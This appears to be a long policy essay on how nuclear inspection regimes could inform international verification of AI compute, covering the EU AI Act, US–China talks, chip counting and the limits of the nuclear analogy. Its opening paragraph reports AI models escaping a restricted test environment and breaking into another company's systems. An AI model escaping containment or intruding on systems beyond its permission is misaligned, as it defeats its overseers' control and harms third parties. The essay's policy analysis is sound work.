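The EU's authority is narrower than its depth of access suggests, because the AI Act generally does not cover testing before a model's release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case fell into a legal grey area, according to press coverage summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports similar incidents at Anthropic and Google. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU’s AI rules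 face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026), so the limits of its authority may soon become clearer.

An unreleased model raises much the same problem as an undeclared building. A developer could train a powerful model and use it only in its own research, and the Commission might have no clear right to examine it. A right to access the servers behind a known model is also not a right to search for unknown data centres. The EU can therefore examine a known model more deeply than any nuclear inspector can examine a plant, but its powers are of little help in finding undeclared models or data centres.

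Outsiders would have trouble judging the Commission's findings because the company's secrets stay confidential. Chinese officials, for example, would have to take the Commission's word that an American model was safe. The IAEA checks Euratom's work, but no international body checks the work of the Commission's AI Office.

The EU does well on the fourth test. It has backed a call for an international body to monitor AI safety, which Finland and Norway made and 20 other countries signed. Such support is easy to give while no such body exists. But European officials are at least not using the AI Act as a reason to reject one, which puts them closer to Euratom's members than to Brazil and Argentina.

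So far the AI Office has relied mainly on talks with developers and written questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal information requests to 24 August. Other countries will give more weight to the Office's right to examine a model from the inside once they have seen the Commission use it.

### The network of national AI institutes

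Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI models. Their joint forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United States and the EU. Christoph describes its work as developing shared approaches to evaluation and documentation. The network has no inspectors and no right of access, and China was not among its founding members in 2024.

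A national institute is a weak judge of its own country's companies, because its government may want them to succeed. Institutes could reduce this problem by copying ABACC, through which Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear facilities. British staff could lead the evaluation of an American model, and American staff could lead the next evaluation of a British or Japanese one. The British and American institutes have already worked together, jointly testing one of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024, with the companies' consent.

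Cross-testing would make the findings more believable, at least among allies. It would not give the institutes a way to find an undeclared model or data centre, so the network cannot yet replace an inspectorate. The network could still prepare for one, because a later treaty could adopt its tests and report format if ten countries already used them. Governments are unlikely to cite the network as a reason to refuse real inspections, because it offers no inspections in their place.

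### A US–China arrangement

The United States and China have not agreed to inspect each other's AI. If they did, their inspectors would easily pass the test of independence, because neither country's inspectors would want to protect the other's companies.

The United States and China could also draw on Cold War practice. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, 30 American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk team stayed for 13 years. Chinese inspectors could similarly live beside a data centre in Texas and record every rack of chips that entered or left, while Americans did the same in Inner Mongolia.

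Inspectors stationed at the gate of a declared site would keep a good count of its chips but would not find a secret site. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and other national surveillance to find secret sites, and promised not to obstruct each other's surveillance. The Alva Myrdal Centre's database contains ten clauses against interfering with such surveillance and seven against concealment, all in bilateral treaties. An AI agreement could forbid either country to hide a data centre's cooling equipment or power supply from satellites. It would also need a right to visit a suspicious building at short notice, which ABACC lacks.

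Remote monitoring with power meters and network taps would save a lot of travel, but it may be harder to agree on because each side might suspect the other of using its devices to spy. That may be a reason to depart from the usual bilateral pattern and create a joint agency like ABACC. The agency's engineers, drawn from both countries, could build the devices together and control the data.

Other governments might suspect that the United States and China would overlook each other's violations to preserve their joint lead. Brazil and Argentina dealt with a similar suspicion by bringing in the IAEA within months of creating ABACC. The United States and China could invite inspectors from, say, India and Switzerland to join their visits and publish a separate conclusion.

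Even an honest inspector may work for a government that is reluctant to accuse anyone. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator, and in this case the suspected violator would itself be a great power. They propose that certain anomalies in compute monitoring should trigger an inspection automatically. For instance, if a site declared as idle began drawing 80 megawatts, inspectors would go there without either president having to accuse the other.

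A bilateral arrangement between the United States and China would cover far more of the problem than ABACC does, because the two countries have about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute. It could also delay a universal rule for the same reason. Once each power could see what the other was doing, it would have less reason to admit anyone else's inspectors, and other countries would have little leverage to insist. Any clause that accepts bilateral inspection "pending" a wider treaty should therefore set a date on which the exception ends, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not do in 2011.

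## Will states accept inspection that the leading powers escape?

Most states have already accepted inspection that the leading powers escape. By 2012, 75 members of the Non-Aligned Movement had concluded an Additional Protocol, although none of the five nuclear-weapon states had accepted the model text without exclusions. Brazil and Egypt still refuse, citing what other countries have failed to do. This is an example of linkage, in which a state makes its own acceptance of inspection depend on another state's conduct.

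Linkage would matter more in AI, because the United States and China are both the leading powers and the places with most to inspect.

### The complaint about unequal duties

Brazil said in its 2008 National Defence Strategy that it would accept no additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on their own disarmament. This position treats the NPT as a bargain in which the nuclear powers' part was to disarm. Brazil can say it has kept its own part, because its constitution has limited nuclear work to peaceful purposes since 1988 and two agencies inspect its plants. The nuclear powers still hold more than 11,000 warheads, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. On this view, the Additional Protocol puts a new burden on the countries that kept the bargain, and by accepting it they give up one of the few things the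 nuclear powers want from them.

Egypt compares itself with its neighbour Israel, a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT. In 1995 the NPT's members extended the treaty indefinitely and, at the same conference, adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Egypt regards that resolution as part of the deal for the extension. Israel still has not joined the treaty, so under an Additional Protocol Egypt would open more of its laboratories to inspectors while Israel's weapons programme stayed closed to them.

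Brazil's argument is hard to answer on grounds of fairness. But inspections in Brazil also reassure Argentina and Chile, which have no nuclear weapons and did nothing to slow disarmament. By refusing the protocol, Brazil withholds that assurance from them.

### Is linkage the real reason?

Unequal duties cannot by themselves explain a refusal, because most countries with the same complaint do not refuse. Brazil and Egypt belong to the New Agenda Coalition, which has pressed the nuclear powers to disarm since 1998. The coalition's other four members (Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) all have a protocol in force. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them, which gives it unusually strong grounds to criticise the nuclear powers. Yet it wants every state to adopt the protocol, as long as adoption stays voluntary. Hiroshima for Global Peace lists Mexico and Indonesia,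 another prominent critic, among the governments that consider the protocol "an integral part" of IAEA safeguards.

The comparison is a little unfair to Brazil, because most of these countries had less to lose. Hibbs names fourteen states that concluded protocols in the two years after the 2010 conference. Nine belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement, and most of the fourteen had limited nuclear activities. Such states could accept inspection without giving up much, and could keep complaining. Mexico has power reactors but does not enrich uranium. South Africa is the closest match to Brazil, but it had closed its enrichment plants before its protocol took effect.

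The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better test, because it gives every member the same duties. Brazil and India both joined, even though it allows challenge inspections at short notice. India, which rejected the NPT for dividing states into two classes, declared a chemical arsenal it had previously denied having and finished destroying it in 2009. This is good evidence that both countries' objections to inequality are sincere, although neither valued chemical weapons as much as it values nuclear technology. Egypt has stayed out of the convention, again citing Israel, which signed but never ratified it.

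Brazil also has secrets to protect, including the centrifuge technology that its navy developed. When the IAEA negotiated inspections at the Resende enrichment plant in 2004, Brazil insisted on keeping the centrifuges behind screens, and the two sides agreed that inspectors could see the surrounding pipes and valves. A protocol would go further by requiring Brazil to declare the workshops that make centrifuge parts. But Germany, Japan and the Netherlands all enrich uranium under the protocol, and managed access lets them shield sensitive designs. Brazil's secrets are therefore a better reason to bargain over how visits take place than to refuse the whole agreement.

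The other is a nuclear-powered submarine, which the navy has pursued since the late 1970s and hopes to launch in the 2030s. Inspectors cannot follow fuel onto a warship, so safeguards agreements allow special arrangements for it, and Brazil has been negotiating one with the IAEA since 2022. The protocol would expose more of the research around the project. Australia has a protocol and is also acquiring nuclear-powered submarines, so the two are compatible in principle. But Australia will receive sealed reactors from abroad, while Brazil is building its own reactor and enriching the fuel, so Brazil would have much more to disclose.

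Egypt may also have wanted to avoid the further questions that an expanded declaration would invite about its past nuclear activities. According to Hibbs, it was one of five countries that the IAEA found, after 1997, to have left such activities undeclared, though South Korea was another and joined anyway. Withholding its signature may also be worth more to Egypt than anything it could gain by signing, since it has little else to offer in exchange for Israeli disarmament.

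The complaint is probably sincere but seldom decisive. It leads to refusal when a country also has something it would rather not show and would lose little by refusing. For example, exporters accepted ABACC in place of a protocol, and Russia sold Egypt four reactors without one. Neither Brazil nor Egypt has specified how much disarmament would be enough, which lets them postpone the decision for as long as they like. By the time Brazil published its strategy in 2008, the world's nuclear arsenals had already shrunk by well over half from their 1980s peak.

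### What the nuclear powers offered in return

Rich countries made an earlier version of this complaint. In the 1960s West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would slow down their nuclear plants and take industrial secrets, while American competitors went uninspected. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to inspection too. Britain followed within days, and the other three nuclear powers later made voluntary offers. The official purpose was to show other states that inspection would not place them at a "commercial disadvantage" (quoted in Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009, *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States*).

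All five powers later added protocols. Uribe and colleagues, who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, found large differences between them:

| | What it reports | Complementary access | Sampling over wide areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Everything in the model text, except matters of direct national security significance | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, with the same exception |
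| United Kingdom | Mainly work done for or with states without nuclear weapons | Yes | Only if it helps to check a state without nuclear weapons |
| France | As for the United Kingdom, with one further omission | Yes | No |
| Russia | Work done with states without nuclear weapons | No | No |
| China | Work done for or with states without nuclear weapons | No | No |

The United States can use its exclusion without giving the IAEA a reason, and the exclusion covers everything under the Department of Defense. Russia's protocol has a similar clause for its "national interest" and doesn't provide for any visits. Much of what Russia reports may also be redundant, because if the other country in a deal has a protocol, that country gives the IAEA the same information.

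Uribe and colleagues credit the United States for preparing its laboratories for visits, and argue that its example leaves no other country an excuse for doing less. Brazil could easily reply that, unlike the United States, it could not exempt its navy's research from a protocol on national security grounds, and that two of the five recognized nuclear powers admit no inspectors under their protocols.

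The offers partly answered the commercial complaint, and Japan and West Germany accepted inspection even though the burden was never equal. In 2009 the United States had only two facilities under regular safeguards, one for highly enriched uranium and one for plutonium from weapons. The offers did little to address Brazil's complaint, because a country that may legally own nuclear weapons does not show that it is disarming by letting inspectors into a power station.

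Inspectors could have addressed the complaint that the leading powers escape inspection by confirming that nuclear material had permanently left those powers' weapons programmes. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to do this under the Trilateral Initiative. Their engineers designed equipment that could confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the shape of the part inside. The governments never put the system into use.

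### AI reverses the order

The NPT required inspections in countries that might build a bomb but exempted the five that already had one. An AI inspectorate that likewise exempted the leading AI powers would check about a tenth of the world's compute and almost no frontier training.

The complaint about unequal duties would therefore be stronger in AI. When Brazil refuses the protocol because of American and Russian warheads, inspectors lose information about nuclear activities that matter. If Brazil refused AI inspection because American data centres were exempt, inspectors would lose very little, and Brazil would be right that they were inspecting the wrong country.

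A fair rule should also be easier to write for AI than for nuclear weapons. The NPT gives nuclear-weapon states and other members different duties, so the two groups have argued for decades about whether each has done as much as the other. International law does not yet give any country a special right to train large AI models, so a treaty could impose the same limits and inspections on every member.

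Negotiators could still create two classes of states without meaning to. They might exempt companies that had trained a model above a certain size before a certain date, much as the NPT recognises countries that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. More likely, each great power would insist on an exclusion for national security. The American exclusion from nuclear inspections does limited damage because weapons plants are mostly separate from power stations. But armed forces can rent the same commercial data centres as civilian customers, so a similar clause in an AI treaty could close any large site in the country to inspectors.

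### What Washington and Beijing accepted in 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and warn each other of accidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed the warnings to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the warnings would cover incidents serious enough to count as national security events, and that Bessent described the proposal as a communication channel rather than a treaty. The American side kept chip export controls out of the talks, although this was the subject China had most consistently wanted to reopen.

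The two governments announced their agreement six days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They are nearly identical, except that only the White House text refers to "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

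Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Before the next summit, Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

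Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the result differ. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Chinese state news agency's more general account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails", then said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

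If Bessent's account is accurate, the promise goes further than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector could hardly tell whether an officer had considered a computer's recommendation or just approved it.

Like nuclear declarations, the alert channel relies on governments to report on themselves, so silence could mean either that nothing had happened or that a government had decided not to report a failure. The exchange on testing could teach each side how the other examines its models, but it would not by itself reveal the results. None of these measures gives foreign officials the right to enter a data centre.

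They may still lead to a treaty. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles. But in November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened controls on chips and remote access. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that while in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Bessent said afterwards that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

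### What China wants from other countries' rules

China objects to AI rules made by groups that leave it out. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' development of AI, and Chinese state media made the same complaint about the American-led supply chain pact of November 2026. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization open to all, and China offered to host it in Shanghai.

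This position suits China, since the United States leads most of the groups that exclude it. It could also help supporters of inspection, because after years of asking for a universal forum, China would find it awkward to reject inspection there on the grounds that too many countries were taking part. China could still object over sovereignty, and its nuclear protocol, which lets no inspector visit, suggests that it would.

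China could also make a linkage argument, refusing inspection for as long as the United States restricts its access to chips. Its argument would be more pointed than Brazil's, because the restrictions apply to the hardware that inspectors would count. American negotiators have so far declined to discuss inspection and chip restrictions together.

### India, Brazil and African states at the UN

Developing countries have had little part in making AI rules. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven major governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Most of the 118 were developing countries, which helps explain why their governments prefer the UN.

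In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue among governments. It scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026 it appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Neither body has the power to inspect anything, so the American vote is a bad sign for any proposed UN body that would.

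India's position is mixed. It hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where it emphasised wider access to the technology, and in November it signed the American-led supply chain pact. Its refusal to join the NPT suggests that it would resist any AI treaty that gave permanent privileges to the states that were ahead at signing.

In July 2025, under Brazil's chairmanship, BRICS leaders issued a statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance. The group also included China, India, Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa. Brazil has since had a more specific grievance, because the American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips sent there. Much of the African Union's AI strategy, adopted in 2024, concerns computing infrastructure, data and skills.

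These governments mainly want access to the technology and a say in the rules, so they might accept inspection in return for chips or cloud computing. Members of the NPT have disputed how much civilian nuclear technology the treaty entitles them to. To avoid a similar dispute, an AI treaty could state how much access members would get, such as a number of hours on a shared computing cluster each year.

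They could also supply inspectors. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that a country with leading AI companies makes a poor inspector, since it might go easy on its own companies or use visits to spy on rivals. The article recommends Australia, which has no frontier developer but has 160 data centres where engineers could test methods. It concedes that Beijing would not see an American ally as neutral. China would find it easier to accept a team that also included Brazilians and South Africans, and the Brazilian and South African governments would have less reason to call the system a tool of the great powers.

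The Lowy Institute also recalls how Australia rescued the nuclear test ban in 1996. India was blocking the text in talks that required consensus, partly because the treaty set no timetable for nuclear disarmament, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Bypassing India produced a treaty with a working network of monitoring stations. But the treaty has never taken effect, because 44 named states must ratify it first. They include India, the United States, China and Egypt, and none of the four has ratified.

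### What the two powers could do first

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem after signing a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests. Each doubted the other's ability to measure the explosions. In August 1988 Soviet scientists brought their instruments to Nevada and measured an American explosion, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The experiment gave both sides shared data about the instruments, though it didn't show whether either had complied in the past. The treaty took effect in December 1990.

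A similar sequence for AI might look like this:

1. The two governments define an "incident" and hold a drill on the alert channel, with a named office at each end.
2. They exchange lists of every data centre above 100 megawatts. Each compares the other's list with its own satellite images.
3. In the same week, joint teams visit one site in each country, count the chips and compare power readings. They publish what they learned about the method and nothing about the host.
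4. Each side gains the right to a few visits a year, at sites that the visitor chooses, with several days' notice.

Only the last step, in which the visitor chooses the site, would provide much evidence about what a country is doing. The earlier steps would be less burdensome and either side could stop after any of them, which makes them easier to accept but also to abandon.

Negotiators would have to decide what counts as an equal exchange, because the United States has about five times as much compute as China. If each country opened sites holding 1 per cent of the world's compute, China would reveal almost 7 per cent of its own and the United States just over 1 per cent. If each instead opened sites holding a tenth of its own compute, the United States would reveal about five times as much as China. China would probably prefer the second formula and the United States the first.

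### Reasons not to take those steps

American opponents could argue that inspection helps whichever country is behind. Managed access would limit what Chinese visitors could learn from a data centre's layout, but some risk would remain, mainly for the country with more advanced sites.

China would run a different risk, because a chip count could uncover Nvidia chips that reached China in breach of export controls, and American officials could use the serial numbers to trace the smugglers. China would therefore have good reason to demand that inspectors keep such findings from the Commerce Department. Congress could object, with equal reason, that American officials would be ignoring evidence of a crime. This may be the hardest practical problem with early chip counts, and it would be easier to solve if the two governments were willing to discuss export controls and inspection together.

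The two governments also have not agreed on a limit for the visits to verify. Without one, visitors might learn only that the other side has more chips than expected, and their government might respond by building faster. Bessent, however, has defended the dialogue by arguing that the two leading AI powers are safer if they know more about each other. Both effects are plausible. The danger would be smaller if the two governments agreed before the visits on a few things that neither would do, even if they could not yet agree on a ceiling for training.

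American law would also delay inspections. Congress had to pass an act in 2006 before the United States could carry out its nuclear protocol. Private companies own most large AI data centres, so compulsory visits by foreign inspectors would almost certainly need similar legislation. Without it, a first visit could happen only at a site whose owner agreed, which is enough for a joint measurement but not for visits that the other side chooses.

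None of these objections rules out the drill or the exchange of lists, and a single joint measurement would carry modest risks if both sides chose the sites carefully. Even one such measurement would go further than anything the two governments have publicly agreed to. It might not satisfy Brazil or India, which would still want access to chips and a vote on the rules, but they would find it harder to refuse inspection by arguing that the leading powers had accepted none.

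## Where does the comparison between nuclear material and AI compute break down?

The Additional Protocol helped inspectors check a promise that states had already made. When the IAEA's Board approved it in 1997, the NPT had for 27 years forbidden most of its members to make nuclear weapons, and inspectors were already visiting their plants. An AI protocol would have no existing agreement to extend, because no treaty limits the training of AI models.

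Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, notes that the use of atomic weapons in the Second World War made their danger clear to everyone. Experts still disagree about whether, when and how advanced AI might threaten international security. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, finds this view of the nuclear case too simple. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading, and governments took more than a decade after the war to create the IAEA.

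The IAEA also opened thirteen years before the NPT took effect. Its early inspections checked narrower promises, such as a buyer's pledge not to use an imported reactor for military purposes. AI inspection would still need a promise to check, but it could likewise begin with a narrow one, such as a pledge that a particular group of chips would run only finished models.

Rivals also need a reason to make an agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them contrasts the NPT with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping the bomb from other countries.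 If either the United States or China expects a lasting lead in AI, it has less reason to accept such an agreement.

### The same chips do permitted and forbidden work

Uranium, like AI compute, has both peaceful and military uses, but inspectors can learn a lot from the material itself. Most reactor fuel contains no more than 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons material usually contains about 90 per cent, and dust from an enrichment plant can show which one the plant has made. An H100 chip, by contrast, looks the same whether it has spent the past week answering customers' questions or running forbidden training.

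Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make the strongest general case against the analogy in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay for AI Frontiers. They describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Plutonium and enriched uranium fit that description. Chips come closest in AI, but smugglers have moved them in large numbers, Chinese companies may learn to make equally good ones, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Horowitz and Kahn also stress that AI is useful across the economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

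These points count more against export controls than against inspection. Smuggling shows that exporters can't reliably keep chips from a determined buyer. If China joined an agreement, it would have to declare its chips, including the smuggled ones, and inspectors would look for any it left out. Their search would still be much harder than that of nuclear inspectors, who can follow radioactive particles.

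A trained model has no nuclear counterpart. Unlike stolen plutonium, stolen model weights can be copied a thousand times. In *Foreign Affairs*, Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche argue that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to publicly releasing a powerful general capability that users can improve. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes this passage and adds that the harm comes later, when people misuse the released model. Counting chips gives inspectors no way to control a model that is already on the internet.

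Röhrlich argues that nuclear technology did not come with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, and that most proliferation crises have been arguments about where the line lay. Governments drew it through years of legal and technical bargaining, and they could do the same for AI. But once governments had agreed on a limit for enrichment, inspectors could measure whether a plant had exceeded it, whereas they have no equally direct measurement for a training run.

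Horowitz and Kahn also object that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If so, this difference could make inspection easier. A state that secretly trained a model slightly above an agreed limit would gain only a slight advantage, so inspectors could tolerate more uncertainty than the IAEA can. This would not hold if a small lead could grow into a decisive one, for instance because a better model speeds up research on its successor.

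### Companies hold the evidence

Governments controlled the most dangerous nuclear technology when they founded the IAEA, but companies lead the development of AI. This difference is smaller for the Additional Protocol, because private companies own many nuclear plants and the protocol covers private workshops that make centrifuge parts. Still, a nuclear plant's owner can usually hide its trade secrets behind a screen while inspectors measure the uranium. At an AI company, the code and training methods that inspectors might need to examine are often trade secrets themselves.

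METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it had to leave out.

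The IAEA also keeps the evidence it collects confidential, so inspections can still be useful when the evidence is secret. But a state cannot delete passages from the IAEA's report to its Board, whereas Anthropic had an agreed right to redact METR's text. An AI treaty would have to give inspectors the right to report all relevant evidence to member governments in confidence, and companies would have to trust those governments not to pass it to competitors.

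Governments would also have to bind their own companies before they could promise much to each other. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast episode, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. Starting at home makes sense, but international talks shouldn't wait, because domestic rules can produce the records that foreign inspectors would check, and negotiators should have a say in what those records contain.

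### Twenty doublings in six years

Iraq's secret programme came to light in 1991, and the model text of the Additional Protocol followed six years later, in 1997. In METR's latest survey, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. If that rate held for six years, task length would double 20 times, growing about a millionfold.

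This calculation illustrates the mismatch between the pace of AI and that of diplomacy, but it is not a forecast. The best public models in METR's survey reached tasks that take a person 27 hours, and 20 more doublings would mean tasks that take about 14,000 working years.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that progress on real work is much slower than METR's results suggest. In Naam's comparison, the tasks that models should complete 80 per cent of the time, extrapolating from METR's results, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing. But even if task length doubled only once a year, it would increase 64-fold while negotiators spent another six years on a text.

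A treaty's technical limits could go out of date just as quickly. The IAEA has used the same figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change. But if better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given AI capability every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 1.6 × 10²³ after six years, well below the 10²⁴ ceiling in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which a limit on training would not cover.

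An AI treaty could let an expert body revise its computing thresholds, much as the IAEA's Board can update the Additional Protocol's technical lists without new ratifications. Governments might resist this, because lowering a threshold could stop a company's most valuable project, while adding a machine part to a nuclear list mostly creates paperwork.

Inspectors would also have less time to catch a violation than the month the IAEA allows for separated plutonium. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, a site with 100,000 H100s could complete 10²⁵ operations in about three days. A monthly visit might find only a finished model, or nothing, so inspectors would need meters or other devices that report continuously.

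### Which kind of nuclear verification does AI need?

Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter essay with James McKeon, separates two kinds of verification that writers on AI often treat as one. The IAEA checks that civilian nuclear programmes within states remain civilian. Arms control inspectors check that rival states keep to limits they have agreed with each other. An American–Chinese limit on training would have features of both:

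| | IAEA inspection | Arms control | American–Chinese limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors check | Civilian nuclear material | Weapons or weapons tests | Mostly commercial data centres |
| Why a state accepts | It has promised not to make nuclear weapons | Its rival accepts the same or similar limits | Its rival accepts the same or similar limits |
| Who can respond to a violation | The IAEA's Board and the UN Security Council | The other party | Mainly the other party |

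The last row matters most. The IAEA can report a violation but cannot punish it, so it depends on the Security Council and on powerful governments. Wasil describes how this failed in the similar system for chemical weapons, whose members suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021. Syria had Russia's support, and tougher measures stalled in the Security Council. The United States and China both have a veto on the council, so neither could expect it to punish the other for breaking an AI agreement. Each would have to rely on the other's fear of losing the agreement, as in arms control.

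Proposals for a worldwide AI inspectorate need to draw on both nuclear safeguards and arms control. In countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, an agency could check commercial data centres much as the IAEA checks nuclear power stations, and the Additional Protocol is a close model for this. It offers much less guidance on why two rivals would limit themselves at the same time. Panda and McKeon point out that arms control has no standard form. The 1987 missile treaty put inspectors at factory gates, while the test ban's monitoring network works entirely from a distance.

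### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but none had calculated that seven inspections were enough or that three were too few. The governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required on-site inspections.

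Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses this story to introduce three warnings for AI:

1. **Access exposes secrets.** To confirm the size of a training run, inspectors might ask how a data centre connects its chips and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how a company trains its models, or which sites do military work.
2. **Better analysis helps spies too.** Software that finds a forbidden training run in a stream of power readings may also work out when a company plans to release its next model. A government can store today's readings and analyse them with tomorrow's software.
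3. **Governments decide how much verification is enough.** Instruments have measurable error rates, but politicians choose how much risk to accept, and opponents of an agreement can present every possible evasion as proof that it is unverifiable.

Daley's main claim is that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. This leaves the other side less certain, and its domestic critics demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better sensors can speed up this cycle because each government must assume that the other will learn more from the same data.

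Nuclear inspectors face the same tension, but some of their tools reduce it. A dust sample, for example, reveals a lot about nuclear work and little about anything else. Daley wants AI monitoring to have similar "filterability", meaning that inspectors can get the answer to the agreed question without the surrounding secrets, and the inspected side can check what they kept. Researchers have reduced leaks of secrets in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state. Negotiators might therefore do better with a crude measurement that reveals little, such as a power reading, than with a precise one that needs a company's training records.

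Daley also proposes that a panel trusted by both sides test claims about cheating before they become arguments in a parliament. Scientists took two decades to do comparable work for the nuclear test ban. For AI, Daley suggests short cycles of joint testing that could start unofficially.

### Was technology ever the main obstacle?

Panda and McKeon accept that missing technology has sometimes limited nuclear verification, but they say the main obstacles have been political and expect the same for AI. Recent events support this view. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the failure to extend the last American–Russian arms treaty largely to the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal, neither of which a better sensor would have resolved. Governments also never used the equipment that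 engineers designed for the Trilateral Initiative.

The Center for Humane Technology argues the opposite, that nuclear limits came about "largely because of technology". In its view, rivals could not trust each other until they had tools to verify what the other side did. The history of test bans partly supports this view. In 1963 the two governments banned the tests they could detect from a distance but failed to agree on a ban for those they could not. Technology seems to have determined which agreements were practical enough to consider, though whether governments made them seems to have depended on politics.

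If politics is the main obstacle, the technical objections to the nuclear analogy matter less than they seem to, but better tools will also achieve less than engineers hope. The Additional Protocol's methods were good enough for 146 states, and Brazil and Egypt refuse it for reasons that better tools would not remove. The Oxford Martin School still makes a reasonable case for technical work, because research now can reduce the cost of verification and the security worries it causes. That may make an agreement acceptable to a future government even if the current one considers it too dangerous.

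### Borrowing tools without copying the institution

Critics of the analogy mostly attack the idea of an "IAEA for AI" that would fully copy the nuclear agency. Hatz finds that many researchers who compare the two fields use nuclear history more modestly, to describe rivalries precisely, to learn which policies failed, or to show that governments once took radical proposals seriously. These uses don't depend on chips and uranium having similar properties.

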